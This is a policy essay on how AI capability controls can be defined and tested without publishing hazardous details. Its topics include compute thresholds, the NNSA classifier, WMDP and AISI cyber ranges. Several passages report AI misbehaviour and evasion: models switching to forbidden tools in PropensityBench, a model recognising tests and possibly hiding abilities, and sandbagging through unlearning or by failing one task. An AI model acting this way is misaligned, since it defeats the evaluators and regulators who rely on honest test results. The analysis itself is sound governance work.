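Bricman acknowledges, citing the al-Qaeda memo, that the questions themselves create an attention hazard, and he suggests diluting them with less sensitive ones. These decoys mislead an attacker, but they also make the score less informative for the developer. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or 10% while getting them all right.

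Another problem for a regulator is that developers mark their own tests and can lie about the results. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the test on secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator, and releases only overall scores. This avoids publishing anything that people could try to guess, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

### A classifier built from cleared indicators

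Officials can also use a sensitive list to train software. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing the AI company Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. It then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

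Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on artificial prompts because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

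These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, since a 5.2% miss rate produced a 3.8% error rate overall. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they are rare enough for everyday use.

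In everyday use, nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose 100 in a million are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 106 would be correct.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic had begun running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic. Anthropic says that it worked well on real conversations, although it wrongly flagged some about events in the Middle East. These were identified as discussions of the news in a further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rate for live traffic, so these examples do not show how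 accurate the classifier is overall.

A user who wanted to infer the indicators would have to send many prompts and see which ones got a reaction. A classifier that only alerts staff gives such a user much less information than SecureDNA's immediate "denied". Anthropic planned to offer its approach to other AI companies, which creates a different risk because every company that receives the indicators adds people who could leak them.

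### Why treaties need lists that people can read

Screening works with a hidden list because the person being screened mostly needs an answer about one order. A wrong answer usually means a delay, and a biosafety officer can correct it. Operators can also change the list quickly. SecureDNA's designers plan to update theirs daily, whereas governments took 20 months to adopt the Novichok amendment.

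Treaty members need to know much more, because they are agreeing to be bound. A government has to explain to its parliament what it will prohibit, write the prohibition into law and judge the cost to its industry. When Shulgin complained that an example in the joint Novichok draft might not be toxic, other governments could look at the structure and decide whether he was right. If they could only have submitted chemicals and received a yes or no, they could not have discussed whether the family was too broad, and an entry aimed at one country's industry might have gone unnoticed for years.

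Cryptography can solve part of this. The drafters could attach a long random number to the complete list and publish a hash of the two together. If they later revealed the list and the number, anyone could confirm that the list hadn't changed. But a hash can't show that the entries were justified.

Members could also share control of the key. Suppose ten governments each held one share and any six could answer a query. Five governments could not read the list, but if five withdrew, nobody could check anything. Requiring fewer shares would make the system harder to shut down but would also make it easier for a small group to read the list. A DNA company that doesn't like a screening program's key holders can choose another program, but a treaty member would have to share control with its rivals.

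For export controls, a query system could at least give exporters fair notice about a particular item, as long as a public law required them to ask. It would suit chemicals and DNA sequences, which have standard written forms, better than pumps.

Governments may not need a treaty to spread this kind of screening. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep selling to American customers. These suppliers would have to accept a list they can't read, but they could drop it by giving up the American market.

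## How AI rules describe a controlled capability

Unlike a chemical or a DNA sequence, an AI capability has no standard written form that a computer could check against a list. It can also change, since a model that fails a task today may complete it next week, after someone connects it to a search engine or trains it further. A capability therefore depends both on the model and on how much effort people put into elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out the model's abilities.

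Listing models by name would work no better than listing products by brand. Testing can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but can't rule it out, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded if the testers had tried harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) says that putting an upper limit on an AI system's capabilities is not currently feasible. Nobody can certify that a model lacks a dangerous capability the way a laboratory can certify that a shipment contains no detectable sarin.

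The setting matters too, even when the model and its tools stay the same. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or a forbidden one, both simulated. The safe tool always returned an error, to test whether a model would switch to the forbidden one. OpenAI's o4-mini had a misuse score of 15.8%, which rose to 59.3% when the researchers presented the tools differently but kept their functions and warnings the same. The benchmark measures what models are inclined to do, not what they can do, but an inspector who tested only one version of the setting would have got a misleading result.

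### Counting computation

Lawmakers have often avoided these problems by counting the arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. For many language models, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). A made-up model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes

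6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above this threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below it.

The lowest thresholds are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Its aim is for governments to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. No government has adopted the draft.

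| Rule | Training computation (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra safety duties |
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the Commerce Department |
| US export rule, January 2025 (withdrawn May 2025) | 10²⁶ or more | Licence to export unpublished model weights |
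| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Developer comes under the law |
| MIRI draft | More than 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of older models | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |

A developer can calculate its total number of operations from its own records, and two inspectors with the same records should agree on the total if the rule specifies how to count. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so the MIRI draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

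Hostile readers learn almost nothing from such a threshold. The biological threshold in the 2023 order revealed slightly more, because it was a thousand times lower than the general one and so showed that officials were worried about much smaller models in that field, but it did not identify any misuse. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have since built genomic models above that threshold, but the order's revocation ended the duty to report them.

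The trouble with counting computation is that efficient models escape. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP now, then in two years it will take

10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and a fixed threshold will miss it by a wide margin. A single invention can have a similar effect. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They also give figures of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier in 2025. Both fall below the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

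A training total also doesn't measure what people do with a finished model. SB 53 counts later training towards the total, and the MIRI draft limits it separately, but neither counts better tools or prompts. The MIRI draft describes direct limits on capabilities as preferable, but it uses computation as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

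Their draft uses the same proxy because nobody could safely test its definition of superintelligence, which is AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector can't wait for proof that a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The European presumption is less strict because a developer can rebut it.

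The withdrawn American rule put a computing threshold into an ordinary export control entry, numbered 4E091. The entry covered model weights, the numbers that training produces, but exempted weights that a developer had published. A company could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights, as it could with software flaws. Weights are also much easier to copy than machines are to ship. Scher considers the intrusion-software entry the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

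### Defining the harm or the help

Other rules describe the harm a model might lead to. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar definition but a threshold of 100 people, and lawmakers later brought the text closer to California's.

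California's law has two layers, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. The computing threshold determines whether the law applies to a company, and the definition of harm describes what the company should look for. A company can check the threshold quickly, but applying the definition is harder because the company has to predict how other people will use its product.

Many definitions rely on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other help available. The 2023 American executive order covered models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses similar language for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the code's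 wording, describing risks from "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Companies thus copy agreed wording much as governments copy Wassenaar entries.

An attacker gains very little from these definitions, because they mention no method and state aims that anyone could guess. They also remain valid for new models, since more efficient training does not change the harm. However, applying them requires a measurement.

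Suppose 10% of beginners complete a test project with ordinary internet access and 25% complete it with a new model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If each group had 50 people, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 0 to 30 points because of chance. Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that result is significant or unproven, and the word "significantly" in the definition wouldn't settle it.

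The comparison also changes over time. Suppose a year later other tools have improved, and 20% of beginners succeed without the model. The same model then provides only 5 points of uplift and may no longer be covered. This can be justified because restricting one product achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. SB 53 follows this reasoning by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. But if each company compares its model with its competitors' latest products, all the models can become more dangerous without any of them being covered.

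Uplift is also a poor fit for some biological models. Pannu and colleagues point out that evaluators developed most of their methods for language models, which people question in ordinary language. A model that produces genetic sequences needs computational tests instead, and its users may be specialists who don't face a beginner's barrier. The EU AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research.

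### Levels that developers write for themselves

The laws leave much of the detail to the companies, as if exporters had to write their own control-list entries and then obey them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and signatories of the EU code must supply one to the EU's AI Office. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

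OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two levels for each, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". These descriptions are too vague to be much use alone, so the framework adds a definition for each field.

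The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the April 2025 definition of High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". With a fixed date, a model can't drop off the list just because its rivals have improved. However, testers have to estimate what people could have done with the tools of 2021, and those conditions become harder to reproduce each year. As AI tools become ordinary, the definition may also cover many models that add little to what everyone already has.

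The High level for self-improvement is even harder for an outsider to check. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024, and a regulator would have to change the test to apply it to another company.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. On 1 September it placed the model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard if nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, because waiting for proof that it has one could mean acting too late. But a company or regulator that applied the standard strictly could list almost any strong model, since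 doubt is always possible.

The description of the Critical level gives attackers no technical help, but assigning that level to a named product may attract them. Anyone who wants to steal a model, or trick one into helping with an attack, now knows which one its developer considers the most capable. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Keeping the rating secret would also have had drawbacks, because customers and governments need the warning.

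Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and both depend on who needs the help. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the definitions on another website, CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold.

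Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new version, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

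The new wording looks more like a higher threshold. In June Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that the model had not reached CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording, though it might still have been correct, because CB-2 has always required help with something new, and a model can give attackers a great deal of help with known weapons without meeting that requirement. Replacing a world-leading specialist is at least a more definite test than "significant help", although few people are qualified to judge whether a model has done it.

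Anthropic lists four versions of the policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. A company can repair a bad definition much faster than governments can amend a treaty, but it can also loosen one just as quickly when a model comes close to meeting it. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons between versions, so readers can at least see what it changed.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. The scores involve judgement and measure the companies' written frameworks rather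 than their practices. Still, two inspectors with only these documents often couldn't settle a disagreement.

### Published lists of dangerous capabilities

Some researchers have published lists more detailed than any of these definitions. Pannu and colleagues took the dangerous outcomes in the May 2024 American research policy and described AI capabilities that could help bring about each one. They want evaluators to assess these capabilities rather than a model's knowledge of particular pathogens, and to prioritize the capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

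They accept that a list of pathogens gives clear boundaries and is still useful for export controls on whole organisms. But they argue that such a list adapts poorly to new technology and can make people feel safer than they are. A model that designs parts of organisms may produce something dangerous that no species name covers. The Australia Group tried to close the same gap with its clause on genetic elements.

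They describe their list as generic and its examples as illustrative. Most lines take an outcome from the policy and add that an AI model might design or predict it, which tells a biologist very little. Some also mention a kind of safeguard a capability could defeat, or the kind of experimental data that would help developers train such a model. None of the lines gives a procedure, but together they suggest where an ambitious reader might look.

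The paper's most informative remark is in the accompanying text, which identifies the only capability on the list that researchers had fully achieved and validated. This is an example of Bostrom's idea hazard. The result was already in the scientific literature, but the remark saved readers the work of finding out which items were real and which were still speculation. A public list can leave that information out, and evaluators, who need it, can get it privately.

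If the list were used as a legal entry, a developer would be uncertain whether a model was covered, because it doesn't specify how well the model must perform. Pannu and colleagues say that someone must first turn the capabilities into standard tests with thresholds set in advance. But to prove that a designed organism works, a laboratory would have to make it, which could cause an accident.

Sehwag and colleagues' taxonomy has 30 headings in four fields: eight each for biological and chemical security, and seven each for cybersecurity and self-proliferation, meaning an AI system's ability to copy, maintain or spread itself. Another table in the same paper gives a total of 50 dangerous capabilities, probably because it includes cyberattack techniques that the taxonomy groups into broader categories. If so, a list's level of detail depends partly on how much space is available.

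Hostile readers probably gain least from the cyber headings, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known techniques that defenders use routinely. The chemical headings come closer to a template hazard because several correspond to stages of a weapons programme. However, each is only two or three words long, so a reader learns that a stage exists but not how to complete it. Self-proliferation had no established list, so the researchers made their own, drawing on how living things survive and reproduce. A new list in a new field can draw attention to ideas that few people had considered, but it also gives evaluators their first shared set of things to look for.

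These headings would not work as legal entries in their present form. The experiments gave each model a simulated tool that supplied the dangerous ability, so the taxonomy describes what a model might do if it had that ability. A regulator using the headings to decide which models need a licence would still have to find out which models have those abilities without the tool.

### A treaty that lists forbidden research

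Limits on computation lose their force as training methods improve, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. Article VIII covers four areas:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the computing thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

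Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general AI abilities. A technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to prevent. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

A laboratory would struggle to apply this because it would have to judge whether an unfinished project will "significantly increase" what AI can do. Scher concedes that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult, and his paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. He mentions a more measurable rule, which would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors could count code more easily than judge the importance of an idea, but the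 limit would also weaken ordinary programming assistants.

The list may also show people which research directions are promising. This matters because useful research can require few chips. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The MIRI draft requires monitoring only for clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s, so a small group could follow up a hint without breaking the chip limits. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group might never learn whether the hint was a good one.

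Some of the draft's categories reveal more than others. Every AI company already wants better training methods and every chip company wants better chips, so listing those goals reveals almost nothing. The category on evading monitored facilities reveals more, because a would-be violator can learn from it what kind of advance would defeat the inspectors. The commentary reveals even more. In it, the drafters explain why each area worries them, give a reason to expect large gains in efficiency, and name several alternative approaches to AI that the treaty might later restrict. The Pentagon cut such explanations from its public technology list, but the MIRI drafters have to persuade governments to accept an unusually intrusive treaty, which they can hardly do without giving reasons.

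Scher answers a closely related objection in his 2026 paper. He acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders, but believes that his own contribution to that risk is small and that the benefit of more detailed proposals outweighs it. He measures neither the risk nor the benefit. His answer is fairly convincing for the four broad categories, because people already work on all of them, but less convincing for the rulings that the technical body would have to make once the treaty was in force.

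Researchers could ask that body whether a project was allowed, and it could revise the boundaries as the field changed. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, for 30 days. Each answer would be more specific than the treaty. If the body ruled that an idea was prohibited, the researcher would learn that specialists thought it might work. The body's research division would also include a representative from every member government, and governments would have to report accidental discoveries to it. The draft calls for secure channels, but the most sensitive findings could still reach the rivals most able to use them.

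For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft instead lists what developers may do. Inspectors would check that the training code used only techniques on an approved list. The draft presents this as a verification measure, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Another advantage is that the list needn't name any forbidden technique. A reader could still look for omissions by comparing the list with published research, but a technique might be missing only because nobody had reviewed it yet. Removing a technique after approving it would reveal much more, as it did when the Australia Group removed a virus from its list.

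The four categories are currently the opinion of a small non-profit. If the United States and China signed the text, the same categories would become the joint judgement of the two leading AI powers, and a government outside the treaty could reasonably take them as advice on where to invest.

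## Testing an AI capability without publishing the test

A capability entry, which controls an AI system because of what it can do, needs a reference test to decide which systems it covers. The British entry for fast computers uses a formula that turns processor speeds into a score, and publishing the formula doesn't help anyone build a computer. A test of whether an AI system can break into a network is harder to publish safely, because it has to contain a network with a way in. Even a carefully worded entry could give away the dangerous part through the test it refers to.

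### What a test can disclose

Drafters don't have to publish or withhold a test as a whole, because different readers need different parts of it.

| Part of the test | Who needs it | What a hostile reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as network attack | Everyone the rule affects | Almost nothing |
| Pass mark | Developers and inspectors | A rough idea of how reliable the best systems are |
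| Time a human expert would need | Lawmakers and developers | A rough idea of how much work a system saves |
| Tasks | Testers | A syllabus, and possibly training material |
| Elicitation method | Testers, and anyone checking a failed result | A way to get more out of a model they already have |
| Name of a model that passed | Its developer, customers and defenders | The product to look for |

The domain, the pass mark and the time a human would need are usually safe to print, though human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, rates its hacking tasks by how long an expert would take. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks in its main set and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AI systems also struggle with some tasks that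 people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Lawmakers can therefore use a figure such as 20 hours to judge roughly how big a task is, but it would make a poor legal threshold.

Publishing the tasks is riskier, and publishing the elicitation method may be riskier still. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which individual techniques raised a model's test scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Such a technique is valuable to anyone with a weaker model, such as one with downloadable weights, because it may let that model succeed at tasks that a published list would only identify.

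### Naming a model that passed

An entry for "AI systems that can attack networks without human help" describes a capability without naming a model that has it. A reader learns that governments think such systems exist or soon will, but would still have to find one. That could mean paying for several models, testing each and risking detection by a developer. If officials announce that a particular model passed the test, the reader no longer has to search.

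Test reports can also include the cost of an attack. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a success as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures help defenders judge how many attackers could afford such an attack, but they also help attackers budget for one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so someone with an ordinary account should not expect the same results.

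The harm from publicly naming a model depends on who controls access to it. The developer of a closed model can vet users and watch for misuse after the announcement, but nobody can recall a model with published weights, and anyone who learns of it from the announcement can run it unobserved. This is already a practical concern. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help is no longer confined to a few closed models.

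Governments still have good reasons to announce results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the December result to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Most could have acted on a warning that "the newest models" can do this. But leaving out the model's name hides little when only a handful of companies could have built it, and makes the claim harder for others to check.

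Under a licensing system, the public entry could describe the class of models, and the regulator could notify the developer of each covered model by letter, as officials do with catch-all controls. Foreign customers would eventually work out which models need a licence, but they would have to ask for one first.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to write tasks that were safe to publish. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The total is 4,157 questions in the paper's first version, but the figures in *ICCU* (2026), a later paper that uses the set, add up to 3,668.

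Each question tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, by asking about something that comes before it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Similarly, an examiner could learn something about whether a person can bake bread by asking what yeast does. The method works only if models that know the harmless fact usually know the dangerous one too.

To filter the questions, the team immediately dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those fields. The team then checked the set against American export controls with help from outside lawyers.

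To check the method, the team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the team trained the models to forget the subject. This suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the private ones. But two models are a small sample, and with only 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by about 8 points in either direction.

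Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A low score is better evidence of safety, but developers can produce one deliberately. The team's unlearning method, which is meant to remove selected knowledge from a model, cut the smaller model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

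That result is good for a developer who wants a safer model, but it would create a loophole in a control entry, because a developer could use the same training to get a model under the pass mark. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that a determined user may be able to recover knowledge that such training was meant to remove. The training also had the unwanted effect of removing much of the model's introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

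The text around the questions may reveal more than the questions do. Li and colleagues explain their choice of questions by dividing an attack in each field into stages, and this breakdown is closer to Bostrom's template hazard than any single question is. An official test could leave that explanation out, but its choice of questions would then be harder to criticise.

In 2025, Götting and colleagues presented the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work, where a correct answer is itself useful advice. They therefore had less room to substitute harmless questions, and they restricted access to the test. This also helps keep the answers out of models' training data.

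The result is public even though the test is not. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols. As with the American notices that declassify only the "fact that" something happened, readers learn that the help exists without receiving any of it. Governments need this information, but it would also be useful to anyone choosing between an AI model and a textbook.

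### How developers report sensitive results

Developers usually publish their test results in model reports, also called system cards. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, has 28 criteria for judging how well a report describes its chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover only the description, so a clear report can get full marks even if the test was bad or the model is dangerous.

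STREAM lets developers withhold details that could create an information or attention hazard. Developers lose no marks for this if they give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that someone without a stake in the product has seen the evidence.

The standard also calls for a sample question and answer from each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. One invented example hides the pathogen, the change to it and the laboratory steps, but shows roughly how long the missing passages are and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. This is enough for a reader to judge how demanding the test is. But redaction protects answers better than questions, because the visible part of a question still shows what sort of help the testers worry about.

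Published reports show why an entry has to specify details that may seem unimportant. For its o3 model, OpenAI took a published test about laboratory protocols and replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless the developer documents the changes. In OpenAI's earlier report on o1, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. An entry that called for testing only the version without safeguards would have missed the higher scores, so testers should try both versions and use the higher score.

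Newer models may recognise a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that a Claude 4.6 model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that the test results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. A model that behaves differently in tests could also hide an ability. Publishing the details of a reference test would presumably make it easier to recognise, especially for models trained on the description.

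### The case for letting outsiders repeat the test

The two editions of the *Singapore Consensus* differ on how much to say about elicitation. The first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says companies and countries may have good reason to tell others about a dangerous system, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The 2026 edition calls for evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success, and its passage on dangerous capabilities does not repeat the warning. Testers could follow both pieces of advice by writing everything down and showing the full record only to vetted readers.

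Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that private tests hold back research on measuring and reducing misuse. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) acknowledges that several developers already share many details with government institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about trusting a company's own safety evidence.

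Outsiders with access to an unpublished test could find mistakes that the testers miss. In AISI's December test, a configuration mistake in the simulated network let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the mistake itself, but if its staff had missed it, nobody without access to the network could have found it. Without access, outsiders also can't work out how often the models would have succeeded if the network had been configured correctly.

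A reviewer can confirm that a model has a capability from the record of one successful attempt, but needs the full elicitation method to judge a failed test. A regulator could therefore withhold the method from most readers and require a second opinion from a vetted reviewer whenever a developer relies on a failed test to avoid a licence.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) instead openly releases a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers. The paper argues that open tests are becoming necessary for observing these abilities under realistic and reproducible conditions. Anyone can repeat such a test and look for faults. However, if a simulated network scores each attempt automatically, a developer can also use it to train a model by rewarding every success. Regulators could use an open test for research and an unpublished one for legal decisions, then publish whether the two rank models in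 the same order.

### One entry in four drafts

Suppose a government wants to control AI systems that can attack a network on their own. Its drafters might consider these four versions:

1. AI systems capable of autonomous attack on computer networks.
2. AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
3. AI systems that take full control of Reference Range A, without human help, in at least 3 of 10 attempts under the designated institute's test conditions. *Note: a human expert would need about 20 hours.*
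4. AI systems that complete the following 32 tasks. (A plan of the network, with the tools and the condition for success in each task, would follow.)

The first draft is a bare label, so an attacker learns almost nothing from it, and it still applies after any change to a model. But developers and inspectors couldn't apply it consistently, because it doesn't specify the kind of network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that Anthropic's model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic could have cited that report to argue that the entry didn't cover its model, and a licensing officer could have cited it to argue the opposite.

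Like other computing thresholds, the second draft is easy to check and reveals nothing about networks, but it covers large models that can't hack, misses efficient ones that can, and ignores computation used after training. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that each increase in computing power during an attack brought further progress, with no plateau. An attacker could therefore make a model more effective by using more computing power during the attack, without increasing the model's training total.

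The full task list in the fourth draft would be the easiest for honest developers to use, because they could run the test in their own offices. Inspectors could run it too and would usually get the same result. But the list would also give hostile readers an ordered plan for an attack, with a way to check their progress at each stage. It would be easy to evade as well, since a developer could train a model to fail just one of the 32 tasks and keep its other abilities.

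The third draft states the outcome and scale but omits the attack route. It is modelled on The Last Ones, a simulated company network (or "cyber range") that AISI built for testing. An attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

### Results on the UK ranges

AISI's results since April 2026 show how the third draft might have worked in practice.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
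|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| End of April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
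| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The draft would have covered Mythos Preview from April, when it became the first model to solve The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first result as 2 successes in 10, one short of the pass mark, while AISI later gave 3. The difference may be due to chance alone. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts on average, its probability of succeeding at least three times in ten is

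1 − (0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸) ≈ 0.62

Two inspectors who each ran ten attempts would therefore disagree about that model roughly 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), even if neither made a mistake.

More attempts would make the result depend less on luck. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of reaching 3 successes out of 10, but only about a 1% chance of reaching 30 out of 100. A typical success on the harder range cost $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000, which is little for a company that can afford to train such a model. Far fewer models would be in doubt, though some will always fall close to the threshold.

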